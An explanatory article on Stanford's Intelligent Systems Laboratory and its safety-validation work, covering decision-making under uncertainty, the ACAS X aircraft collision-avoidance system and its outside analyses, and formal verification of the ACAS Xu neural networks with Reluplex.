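# The Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory and the safety validation of autonomous systems

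## The laboratory and the problem it studies

The Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL) is a research group in Stanford University's Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Its members design algorithms that make decisions under uncertainty for aircraft, drones, self-driving cars and other machines, and develop methods for checking that these machines behave safely. Mykel Kochenderfer, an associate professor in the department with a courtesy appointment in computer science, directs the group. The group takes three approaches to safety. It computes decision rules from probabilistic models of the world, proves properties of neural network controllers, and searches simulations for failures to estimate how likely they are.

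Some of these methods are older than the laboratory. Kochenderfer finished a doctorate in informatics at the University of Edinburgh in 2006, then spent seven years on the technical staff of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research centre in Massachusetts where he still consults, according to an instructor biography, *Dr. Mykel Kochenderfer*. There he modelled air traffic and worked on collision avoidance. That work led to ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and chooses its instructions by optimising over a probabilistic model. SISL's methods come partly from ACAS X, which began at Lincoln Laboratory, not at SISL, under the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator.

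Biographies of Mykel Kochenderfer differ in how much they credit to him. Stanford University writes that his early work led to the establishment of the ACAS X programme, while *Mykel Kochenderfer*, a profile from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says his work led to an international standard. The first wording is safer, since an aviation standard takes many engineers and regulators.

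Kochenderfer joined the Stanford faculty in 2013 and founded SISL there. Aviation has remained central to the group's work, but his publications also cover wildfire surveillance, ambulance routes for stroke patients, geothermal wells and a walking exoskeleton. Most of these problems require a person or machine to act on incomplete information.

### Deciding with imperfect information

The designers of a self-driving car have to decide when it should brake at a crosswalk, given that its camera sometimes misses people and sometimes reports people who aren't there. Braking for nothing annoys the passengers and risks a rear-end collision, but failing to brake may kill someone.

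SISL's usual starting point is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice. The *state*, s, is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next. For a car approaching a crosswalk, it includes the car's speed, its distance from the crosswalk, and whether a pedestrian is in the road. An *action*, a, is something the car can do, such as braking or driving on. The *transition probability*, T(s′ | s, a), is the chance that the next state will be s′ if the car takes action a in state s. The *cost*, C(s, a), is a number for how bad it is to take that action in that state. (Many authors use rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.) A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the designer wants the policy with the lowest expected total cost.

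The Bellman equation describes that lowest cost:

V(s) = min over a of { C(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) }

V(s) is the expected total cost from state s onward if every later choice is the best one available. The sum Σ runs over all possible next states s′ and weights each one's future cost by its probability. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later costs count less. For a task that soon ends, the designer can set it to 1. The best action in s is the one that attains the minimum.

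V appears on both sides of the equation, but if the task has an end, V can be computed by starting there and working backwards, which is called dynamic programming. For example, the car might have two moments at which it can act, with invented penalties of 2 for braking gently at the first, 5 for braking hard at the second, and 1,000 for hitting someone. Braking at either moment always avoids hitting the person.

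The calculation starts with the second moment. If a pedestrian is in the road, braking hard carries a penalty of 5 and driving on carries a penalty of 1,000, so V = 5. If the road is clear, there is, say, one chance in a thousand that someone steps out too late for the brakes. Driving on then has an expected penalty of 1, which is less than the 5 for braking, so V = 1.

If the road is clear at the first moment and there is a 2% chance of a pedestrian by the second, driving on has an expected cost of 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.08. This is less than the 2 for gentle braking, so the car should carry on. If a pedestrian is already in the road and has a 90% chance of still being there at the second moment, driving on has an expected cost of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, so the car should brake gently now. Braking early for people the car can see follows from the costs and probabilities, without anyone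 having written a rule for it.

All of this assumes that the car knows the state, and with a poor camera it doesn't. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds noisy measurements. The car keeps a *belief*, b, which is a probability for each possible state, and the policy now assigns an action to every belief. After taking action a and receiving measurement o, the car updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

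b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum over the old states s gives the car's prediction of where things have moved. O(o | s′) is the chance of getting measurement o if the true state is s′, and ∝ means the car rescales the results to add up to 1. The Bellman equation keeps its form, with beliefs replacing states and an average over possible measurements replacing the average over next states.

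At the second moment, suppose the car starts with a 10% belief that someone is in the road. Its detector fires for 90% of real pedestrians and for 5% of empty crosswalks. If it fires, the belief rises to 67%. If it stays silent, the belief drops to about 1.2%, but the car should still brake, because driving on has an expected loss of about 12.5, against 5 for braking hard. The two options break even at a belief of 0.4%. A second silent reading, a split second later, lowers the belief to about 0.12% and the expected loss of driving on to 2.2, so the car can then drive on.

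In a Stanford HAI interview, *Designing Decision-Making Algorithms in an Uncertain World* (2022), Kochenderfer traces the justification for minimising expected cost to economics. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences obey a few consistency axioms (if you prefer apples to bananas and bananas to cookies, you prefer apples to cookies) can put a number on each outcome and choose the action with the best expected number. The theorem doesn't supply the numbers, so somebody has to choose them and defend the choice. If the cost of hitting a pedestrian is lowered from 1,000 to 100, the same car, with the same camera, drives on after a single reading that detects no one.

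The other difficulty is the size of the problems. Seven variables with ten possible values each make ten million states, and even a problem with only two states has a continuum of possible beliefs. Much of SISL's research goes into approximations that make such problems tractable. One example is BetaZero (2024), by Robert Moss, Anthony Corso, Jef Caers and Kochenderfer. It searches ahead from the current belief, as a chess program searches ahead from a position, and uses neural networks trained beforehand to estimate which actions are promising and what rewards or penalties they will bring. According to the abstract that Stanford HAI reproduces, it outperformed the leading POMDP solvers in experiments on a variety of tasks, including a mineral-exploration problem.

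### Designing a policy and checking one

An optimal policy is optimal only for its model, and the model can be wrong. In the Stanford HAI interview, Kochenderfer gives the example of a van that blocks the car's view of a pedestrian. If that van is at the crosswalk above, the detector is silent twice. The car's model treats the two readings as independent evidence, so the car lowers its belief that a pedestrian is there to 0.12% and drives on. Every step of that calculation is correct given the model, but the van caused both silent readings, so they carried no information and the belief should have stayed at 10%. The true expected cost of driving on is about 101, twenty times the cost of braking.

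Kochenderfer notes that a decision-maker may be uncertain about the effects of its actions, the state of the environment, how others will respond, and whether its model of the world is right. Transition probabilities and beliefs can represent the first three. The last is harder because designers can model only the doubts that occur to them. The system can also go wrong for more mundane reasons, such as an approximate solver, badly chosen costs, or an onboard program that differs from the policy the designer computed.

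Checking a policy is therefore a separate job from designing it, and two words for that job are easy to mix up. *Validation* means checking, by any method, that a system behaves as required in the conditions it will meet. *Verification* means proving that a stated property holds for every case in a stated set, which makes it one of the tools of validation. (Software engineers often draw the line elsewhere: for them verification compares a program with its specification, and validation compares it with what its users need.)

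An engineer might prove, for instance, that the car brakes at every speed up to 50 km/h whenever its belief that a pedestrian is present exceeds 0.4%. Test driving could not establish this, because there are infinitely many speeds and beliefs. But the theorem would still hold when the car hits someone behind the van, because the car's belief there is only 0.12%. A simulation that varies whether parked vans are present could expose the flaw, if the tester thought to include them. However, simulations that find no failures don't show what happens in cases that nobody simulated.

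SISL works on both kinds of method. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), Corso, Moss and colleagues from Stanford and NASA's Ames Research Center reviewed ways to test a machine without looking inside its controller. Corso's doctoral thesis under Kochenderfer, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (2021), tested a rule-based driving policy in encounters with a pedestrian at a crosswalk and with several other vehicles at a T-intersection.

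### The textbooks

Three textbooks cover the design side. Kochenderfer wrote the first, *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2015), with contributions from eight others, and it was published in a Lincoln Laboratory book series. It covers the theory of choosing actions from imperfect observations, with applications from speech recognition to airborne collision avoidance. *Algorithms for Optimization* (2019), by Kochenderfer and Wheeler, explains how to find the best design for an engineering system when there are constraints, competing objectives and uncertain measurements of success. *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022), by Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, covers the same subject as the first book more broadly, starting with single decisions and moving on to sequences of them. All three are free online as PDFs, and a second edition of the optimisation book is due in January 2027. The 2022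 book has one chapter on validation, which *Algorithms for Validation* (2026) now covers at book length.

### The Stanford Center for AI Safety

Kochenderfer is also one of three co-directors of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, a wider body within the School of Engineering. The Center launched in 2018, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, and he became co-director that year. The Stanford center is separate from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that dates from 2022. Dan Hendrycks is the nonprofit's best-known figure, and its *AI Safety Research* page covers catastrophic risks such as AI races and rogue AIs.

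It is less clear who founded the Stanford center than when it was founded. An early Stanford Center for AI Safety brochure for companies lists a team of four professors without calling them founders: Clark Barrett and David Dill, who work on formal verification; Dorsa Sadigh, who works on robots that interact with people; and Kochenderfer. As of November 2026, Barrett and Kochenderfer direct the center with Grace Gao, a navigation specialist, and Kiana Jafari is executive director, according to the center's *Our People*. Dill, now emeritus, and Sadigh remain affiliated faculty.

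The research agenda has widened with the staff. The early brochure had three topics: formal techniques, learning and control, and transparency. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026) has five:

- autonomous and safety-critical systems
- verification, validation and assurance
- the safety of foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots)
- human oversight of AI
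- governance and policy

SISL's work on aircraft and cars falls mostly in the first two. Kochenderfer has also moved into the third with a language model evaluation project that Schmidt Sciences lists in its AI safety programme.

Government, industry and philanthropy fund the Center. The *Executive Overview* names the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation as federal sponsors, Torc Robotics and Accenture as core members, and Ford, Siemens, IBM, GE Global Research, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute as further sponsors. Companies pay between $50,000 and $300,000 a year. Top-tier members help faculty define flagship projects. Members who give extra money may ask that it go to a particular research area or professor, but the programme director decides. The Center shares the results of member-funded research with the public as well as with members.

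SISL's people are most visible in the Center's teaching and postdoctoral posts. Kochenderfer teaches Decision Making under Uncertainty in the autumn. In winter Sydney Katz, a co-author of *Algorithms for Validation*, teaches Validation of Safety-Critical Systems, which has the same course number with a V added. Katz and Moss are both postdoctoral scholars at the Center. Katz works on verifying autonomous systems, and Moss works on assessing their risk. Duncan Eddy and Marc Schlichting, two more of Kochenderfer's co-authors, are also postdoctoral scholars there and work on learning-based ways to test for failures. Corso was the Center's executive director before Jafari.

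## Computing a collision-avoidance policy: ACAS X

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the last safeguard when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart and the pilots haven't seen each other. Work on such systems began soon after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The US Congress made TCAS compulsory after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California, and regulators worldwide now require it on large passenger and cargo aircraft. ACAS X, the Lincoln Laboratory system, is its intended successor.

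### Why TCAS was hard to improve

TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and estimates their range, bearing and altitude from the replies. If one of them may become a threat, the pilots hear "Traffic, traffic" and start looking for it. If the danger grows, TCAS issues an advisory, which may tell the pilots to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, for example, but never to turn.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how TCAS picks an advisory. TCAS extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and calculates when they will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If both the time and the distance are small, it models a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot responds after five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of g. It picks the direction that gives more separation,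 then the gentlest rate that gives enough.

Real pilots and sensors are less regular than that, so engineers added many hand-written rules to compensate. The rules are hard to change because they are closely tied to one kind of radio surveillance and to the way aircraft fly today. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that engineers needed nearly six years to develop and validate version 7.1, although it contained only a few changes.

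A collision over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002 exposed the weakness of assuming a single pilot response. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended instead, because an air traffic controller had told them to, and the second crew followed TCAS and also descended. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that the aircraft would not have collided if TCAS had detected that the first crew was not complying and told the second to climb. TCAS's rules did not allow that reversal. Engineers later added a fix for this situation, but pilots can depart from the assumed response in many other ways.

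TCAS also alerts pilots when nothing is wrong. In more than four years of US monitoring, 51% of advisories occurred when pilots were flying by sight with a planned vertical gap of 500 feet. Another 12% occurred during approaches to parallel runways. Aircraft will fly closer together as satellite navigation improves, so the same rules would produce more unnecessary alerts.

### From a model to a table

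The FAA began formal research on a replacement in 2009. For ACAS X, the engineers specified how aircraft and pilots tend to behave and how bad each outcome would be. A computer then derived the policy from those specifications, replacing hand-written rules about when to alert.

von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, rebuilt an early published version, which is simple enough to describe in full. Two aircraft are at most 40 seconds from the moment when one will be directly above, below or in the path of the other. The state consists of their height difference, their two vertical rates, the advisory from a second ago, and whether the pilot is following it.

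The model then gives probabilities for the next second. The intruder's vertical rate changes at random, typically by up to 180 feet per minute each second. The equipped aircraft's vertical rate changes in the same way when its pilot is not following an advisory. A pilot who has been told to climb or descend has a one-in-six chance each second of starting to comply. The average delay is therefore about five seconds, as in TCAS, but the model allows some pilots to react at once and others to take much longer.

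A near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, has a large cost. Starting an alert, strengthening it and reversing its direction have small costs, and ending an alert earns a small reward. The computer solves the Bellman equation backwards, as in the crosswalk example. It starts at the moment of possible collision, when the only cost left is that of an NMAC, and works back one second at a time to 40 seconds before that moment. For each second, it records the expected total cost of every advisory, and of issuing no advisory, at each point on a grid of heights and vertical rates.

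Working backwards accounts for every possible trajectory without listing them. Kochenderfer and colleagues estimated that there are more possible trajectories than particles in the universe, yet the calculation took ten minutes on a desktop computer. It produced a table of about 300 megabytes. Researchers later tried to replace the table with neural networks for ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft.

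In flight, the system updates its belief about the positions and speeds of the aircraft once a second from the latest sensor readings. The belief is stored as a set of weighted possible states. For each possible advisory, the system looks up in the table the costs at the grid points around those states, averages them by weight, and selects the advisory with the lowest average. This takes less computation than solving a full POMDP, because the table treats the state as known and uncertainty about it enters only at the lookup. The system also adjusts the scores for factors the table leaves out, such as proximity to the ground and coordination with the other aircraft's equipment.

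### When silence is the best policy

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an NMAC carries a penalty of 1 and an alert carries a penalty of 0.01. If the risk of an NMAC is 0.10 without an alert and 0.02 with one, the expected penalty is 0.10 without an alert and 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03 with one, so the system should alert. If the risks are 0.005 and 0.001, the expected penalties are 0.005 and 0.011, so the system should not alert, even though an alert would make an NMAC five times less likely. With these penalties, an alert is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than one percentage point.

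Alerting later is sometimes better than alerting now or never alerting. Suppose two aircraft are in level flight at the same altitude, half a minute apart, and an immediate alert would again have a total cost of 0.03. Over the next ten seconds, there might be a 70% chance that they drift apart, leaving a risk of 0.001 with no alert. In the other 30% of cases, the system alerts late, which costs 0.01 and leaves a risk of 0.03, for a total of 0.04. The expected cost of waiting is 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.0127, less than half that of alerting now.

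Waiting also shows which aircraft will end up higher, so the system is less likely to choose the wrong direction and have to reverse. Unlike TCAS, the optimised policy delays alerts in this way when aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

As with the car at the crosswalk, the policy is optimal only for its model and the costs people chose. Lowering the cost of an alert from 0.01 to 0.001 makes alerting the best choice in the low-risk case above. The Lincoln Laboratory team set the costs by computing a table, simulating its behavior, and changing the costs when they or the pilots disliked the result.

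### Simulation and tuning

The standard measure of safety is the *risk ratio*, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 5% means that 5 NMACs occur with the system for every 100 without it. Those 5 include both NMACs that the system failed to prevent and new ones that its advisories caused.

For the 2012 study, Kochenderfer and colleagues replayed radar recordings of more than 100,000 encounters that had set off TCAS. NMACs are too rare to count in such recordings, so the team also generated encounters from a statistical model of US airspace. They added models of particular procedures and a set of unlikely but difficult encounters from earlier TCAS testing. After six rounds of simulation and adjustment, ACAS X issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS overall.

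The study contains two figures for the safety gain, 47% and 54%. The plotted risk ratios, 8.96% for TCAS and 4.80% for ACAS X, imply a reduction of about 46%, so the lower figure is nearly right. (The risk that remained was about 54% of the original, which may explain the other one.)

However, ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. The engineers had not included these approaches in the model used for optimisation, so the policy treated two aircraft flying side by side towards neighbouring runways like any other close pair, even though they are rarely in danger. The remedy was a separate variant, Xo, with its own table for the aircraft on the next runway.

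The 2013 study describes fifteen months of tuning, in which the team computed and tested nine versions of the logic. All nine were substantially safer than TCAS in simulation. Pilots would have hated the first version because it reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it changed direction ten times in 21 seconds without resolving the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. Early versions also issued too many advisories to climb or descend, so the team raised the general penalty for alerting and added one that grew with the gap between the advised vertical rate and the current one.

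Holland and colleagues estimated the final risk ratio from millions of encounters generated by a model built from nine months of US radar data. They ran TCAS and ACAS X on identical encounters, with the same sensor noise and pilot response. The ratio was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X, a reduction of 59%. New NMACs caused by advisories fell by half, and NMACs that the system failed to resolve fell by two thirds.

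The paper's abstract and summary table give ACAS X a 59% lower alert rate than TCAS, but the body of the paper gives 50%. Climb and descend advisories, the most disruptive kind, fell by 28%. Advisories that later required a steeper climb or descent rose by 6%, because ACAS X starts with the gentlest instruction that should work and strengthens it if necessary.

The safety comparison is better evidence than the absolute risk ratios. TCAS had a ratio of 8.96% in one study and 3.60% in the next, so the ratio depends heavily on the simulated encounters and pilots. The alert comparison relied mainly on encounters that had triggered TCAS, a sample poorly suited to finding cases where ACAS X would alert and TCAS would not. Lincoln Laboratory also built the system it was testing, which is one reason to look at what outsiders found.

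### Outside analyses of the table

von Essen and Giannakopoulou, working at NASA's Ames Research Center, used probabilistic model checking, which calculates the probability of an event across all states of a model instead of sampling them. They examined the earlier published design because they did not have access to the current one. In the worst starting state, the probability of an NMAC was about 7 in 10,000. If the pilot always obeyed at once, the worst case fell to about 2 in 100 million. Nearly all the remaining risk in the model therefore came from slow or absent pilot responses, which a better table can only partly offset.

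They also found states in which the policy issued no alert although an NMAC was likely. With both aircraft level and less than 100 feet apart vertically, this happened in roughly the last 12 seconds. They attributed the missing alerts to the costs used in the optimisation, not to a programming error. The chance of reaching such a state was at most 0.3% from any starting point they considered.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins checked a later version of the Xa table in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015). They first worked out a "safe region" for each advisory, which is the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have an NMAC. They used a computer theorem prover to prove that these regions are safe. They then compared the regions with the advisory at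 each of the table's 648.6 billion grid points, leaving out one recently added advisory.

With a pilot delay of three seconds, at 97.7% of the points either the table's advisory was provably safe or no available advisory was. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, a different advisory would have been provably safe. In one of these counterexamples, the equipped aircraft is climbing fast and the intruder, 1,200 feet above it, is descending just as fast. If both continued, they would pass through the same altitude well before they came close horizontally. The table's advisory is "do not climb", so the pilot levels off and flies into the intruder's path.

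The 2.3% is a share of grid points, which are not equally likely in flight, so it is not a probability of collision. The proof also assumes that the pilot follows the same advisory forever, whereas ACAS X can change it a second later and would have done so in many of the counterexamples. The 97.7% does not guarantee safety either, because the proof assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. It also covers only the grid points, and in flight the system mostly interpolates between them.

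The developers traced the levelling-off case largely to inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, and in 2015 they were improving that part of the system. They were also discussing whether to build the safe regions into ACAS X, for instance by replacing any advisory that fell outside them. The researchers who examined the system were outsiders but not fully independent, since the FAA paid for their work and they collaborated closely with the ACAS X team.

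Later proofs dropped the assumption that the intruder flies straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) models the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may make the worst possible choice at every moment, and proves that under stated conditions the equipped aircraft always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision. The conditions include limits on how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, because no strategy is certain to escape a more agile aircraft. These proofs apply to models of the encounter, not to the entries in the table. Kochenderfer and others instead applied adaptive stress testing to ACAS X, which searches simulations for likely failures.

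### The Washington collision and the wait for ACAS X

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The jet's TCAS warned the crew of traffic about 20 seconds before the collision. It gave no advisory because TCAS does not issue them to descending aircraft below 900 feet, a limit its designers chose to reduce nuisance alerts.

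The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, simulated the same encounter with ACAS X. Wagner (2026) presented the results to the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. ACAS Xa, the airliner version, gave the traffic warning 8 seconds earlier than TCAS. The crew could have used that time to look for the helicopter, but pilots are not supposed to manoeuvre on a traffic warning alone.

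Xa has the same altitude limits as TCAS, so it would not have issued an advisory either. When the investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet in simulation, the risk of an NMAC fell by more than 90%. This gain came from allowing advisories at lower altitudes. Wagner gives no figure for TCAS with the same lower limit, so the result does not show how much the optimised table contributed. A developmental version of Xr, installed on the simulated helicopter, cut the risk by more than 50% with the jet's TCAS limits unchanged.

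The NTSB cannot make aviation rules, but in 2026 it recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft that must carry TCAS, and that operators retrofit it to existing ones. It also asked the FAA to evaluate lower altitude limits, and to require ACAS Xr on rotorcraft in the busiest controlled airspace once a standard exists.

Adoption has been slow. In 2015 Jeannin and colleagues expected ACAS X to be operational around 2020. In June 2026, according to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance*, Xa had approval for European airspace but no airline was using it. The FAA has also approved Xa's standards, but existing rules require Xa only on aircraft with an entirely new type certificate. A product manager at ACSS, which makes TCAS equipment, told AIN that under those rules he expected to see Xa in use between 2035 and 2040. ACSS planned to certify Xu in 2027 and Xr around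 2029. Other planned versions include sXu, for small drones, and Xp, a cheaper small-aircraft version that only receives other aircraft's broadcasts.

Congress could speed this up, but the legislation it negotiated after the accident focuses on a different technology, ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast and can show them to pilots. The agreement in principle of 17 November 2026 would require ADS-B In on aircraft that already have to broadcast their positions. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) describes the agreement without mentioning ACAS X.

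The final deal, which congressional leaders announced on 7 December, sets a deadline of 31 December 2031 for ADS-B In but only directs the FAA to develop a plan for ACAS X, as Walsh (2026) reports in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*. The earlier House bill went further by including an evaluation of lower altitude limits for Xa and a committee to consider requiring Xa on more types of aircraft, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Side-by-Side Comparison of Aviation Safety Bills*. Neither chamber had voted on the deal when leaders announced it.

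## Proving properties of neural-network controllers

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft, can issue advisories to turn as well as to climb or descend. Its table for turns depends on seven variables: the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. That makes the table much larger than the one for airliners. Kochenderfer's group tried to shrink it with neural networks, and then needed a way to prove what those networks would do.

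### Compressing the table

The optimisation produces a table of scores that takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning out the grid leaves 120 million states, each with a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Those 600 million numbers still take up more than 2 GB. A modern computer can hold that easily, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, looked for a version that would run on existing avionics. They judged 120 MB small enough, and trained a 2.4 MB neural network to imitate the table.

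Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. The usual loss is the squared difference between the network's scores and the correct ones. However, the two best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can reverse their order. Suppose the scores in the table are −1.0 for a weak left turn and −1.2 for clear of conflict, and the advisory with the highest score is chosen. A network that outputs −1.15 and −1.05 is off by 0.15 on each score and picks the wrong advisory. Outputs of −0.85 and −1.35 have errors of the same size but lead to the right one.

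The team therefore used an asymmetric loss, which increases the penalty when the network scores the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high. The network kept 90–94% of the table's turn advisories with this loss, compared with 72–74% with the ordinary one. It had to estimate the scores rather than only pick the best advisory, because ACAS Xu averages the scores over several possible states before it chooses.

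The network was accurate but took 50 times as long as a table lookup. ACAS Xu may have to handle 30 intruders at once, and evaluate several possible states for each, within one second. The team therefore divided the table by time to loss of vertical separation (nine values) and previous advisory (five values), and trained a small network for each of the 45 combinations. Only one network runs for any given state, so this approach was slightly faster than the table.

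The first set of 45 networks was less safe than the table, and the team found two causes. One was the table's penalty for declaring an encounter over while the aircraft are still on course to pass close to each other. The penalty starts abruptly at a boundary, and networks approximate sudden jumps poorly. The team removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output with a formula.

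The asymmetric loss caused the other problem by widening the gap between the best score and the next best. As a result, the adjustments that ACAS Xu makes to the scores in flight no longer changed the advisory when they should have. The team corrected this by applying the adjustments before deciding which advisory the training should favour.

Julian and colleagues compared the versions in 10 million simulated encounters:

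| Version | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.472 | 67.05% | 2.70% |
| First 45 networks | 1.846 | 56.68% | 4.75% |
| Penalty removed from training | 1.564 | 60.98% | 4.35% |
| Final 45 networks | 1.451 | 65.13% | 3.14% |

The final networks did about as well as the table on safety. They had roughly 21 fewer near mid-air collisions in 10 million encounters, probably too small a difference to show that they are safer. They reversed the direction of a turn more often.

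### Searching for a counterexample

Jeannin and colleagues could check the airliner table entry by entry, but a neural network computes an output for any combination of inputs instead of storing a table. Testers may miss a combination that produces a dangerous output because it lies between two they have tried.

Kochenderfer and Julian had already worked on this problem with three verification researchers, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and David Dill. Their paper *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm that looks for an input that violates a property. If it finds one, the property is false. If it shows that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the stated region.

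Almost everything in such a network is linear. Each hidden node adds up its inputs, multiplied by fixed weights, and then applies the ReLU function max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Without the ReLUs, the search would only require solving linear equations and inequalities, which the simplex method has done efficiently since the mid-twentieth century. But each ReLU adds two possible linear cases. It is *active* when its output equals its input and *inactive* when its output is 0. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰, far too many to try one by one.

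Reluplex puts off these choices. It represents each hidden node by two variables, for its values before and after the ReLU, and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU relation. It then fixes one violated constraint at a time, as simplex does.

The paper's example is a network with one input x, two hidden nodes and one output y. The first node receives x and the second receives −x. Writing p and q for their values before the ReLU, and P and Q for their values after it, the conditions are:

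p = x, q = −x, P = max(0, p), Q = max(0, q), y = P + Q

Can an input between 0 and 1 produce an output between 0.5 and 1? Reluplex starts with every variable at 0:

| Repair | Condition that this breaks |
|---|---|
| Raise y to 0.5, the bottom of its range | y = P + Q |
| Raise P to 0.5 | P = max(0, p) |
| Raise p to 0.5 | p = x |
| Raise x to 0.5 | q = −x |
| Lower q to −0.5 | None, since Q is already 0 |

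The answer is yes, with x = 0.5, and the algorithm never had to choose a case for either ReLU. (The paper states that this network's output always equals its input. That is true only when the input is not negative. In general the output is the absolute value of x.)

Reluplex may need to split a problem into cases to prove that no input can produce a given output. Suppose the question is whether an input between −0.4 and 0.4 can produce an output of at least 0.5. Each hidden node can output at most 0.4, so these limits alone would allow a total of 0.8 and don't rule out 0.5. Reluplex can then split on the first node, treating its active and inactive states as separate cases. If the node is active, x is at least 0, the second node outputs 0, and y is at most 0.4. If it is inactive, x is at most 0, the first node outputs 0, and y is again at most 0.4. These two cases cover all of the infinitely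 many inputs in the range, so none of them can produce an output of at least 0.5.

In the experiments, Reluplex split on a node only after repairing it five times. It also kept tightening the limits on each variable, which often determined the states of the remaining ReLUs once it had split on about a tenth of them. With a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved each of eight simple queries in at most 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three.

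Some networks may still be too hard to verify. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete by showing how to build a network that encodes any logical formula of a standard kind (3-SAT). A method that verified every ReLU network quickly could therefore be used to solve every other problem in NP quickly, and nobody has found such a method. The result doesn't prove that verification needs exponential time or that any particular network is hard to verify.

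### Ten properties of ACAS Xu

The team applied Reluplex to an early prototype of the ACAS Xu networks. It also had 45 networks, with 300 hidden nodes each, but in these the lowest score wins. They tested ten properties, some on most of the networks and some on only one:

| Property | Networks tested | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant and much slower intruder, the score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
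| 2. In the same situation, clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| 3. If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is never clear of conflict | 42 | Proved for all |
| 4. The same, if the intruder is moving away but more slowly than the aircraft behind it | 42 | Proved for all |
| 5. For a nearby intruder approaching from the left, the advisory is strong right | 1 | Proved |
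| 6. For an intruder far enough away, the advisory is clear of conflict | 1 | Proved |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8. With a large vertical separation after a weak left, the advisory is clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Counterexample |
| 9. For a nearby intruder after a weak right, the advisory changes to strong left | 1 | Proved |
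| 10. For a distant intruder after a strong left, the advisory is clear of conflict | 1 | Proved |

Each property also sets exact ranges for the inputs. Property 5, for example, covers only intruders 250 to 400 feet away, at particular angles and speeds.

The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, an input for which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 were harmless. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after a turn they may give the clear-of-conflict advisory a poor score even when the intruder is far away. The developers decided that this was acceptable, which meant that the property had been specified wrongly.

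These results apply only to the prototype, not to the networks that Julian and colleagues tested in 2018, which have different parameters and 270 hidden nodes each. They also don't apply to the table, which was still the main focus of ACAS Xu development in 2017, when the networks were only a possible replacement.

### Faster verifiers, and the problem of rounding

In 2017, Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove property 1 for 41 networks, or 2.7 hours per network. Some of its developers built a successor, Marabou, in 2019, and other groups have since developed faster methods.

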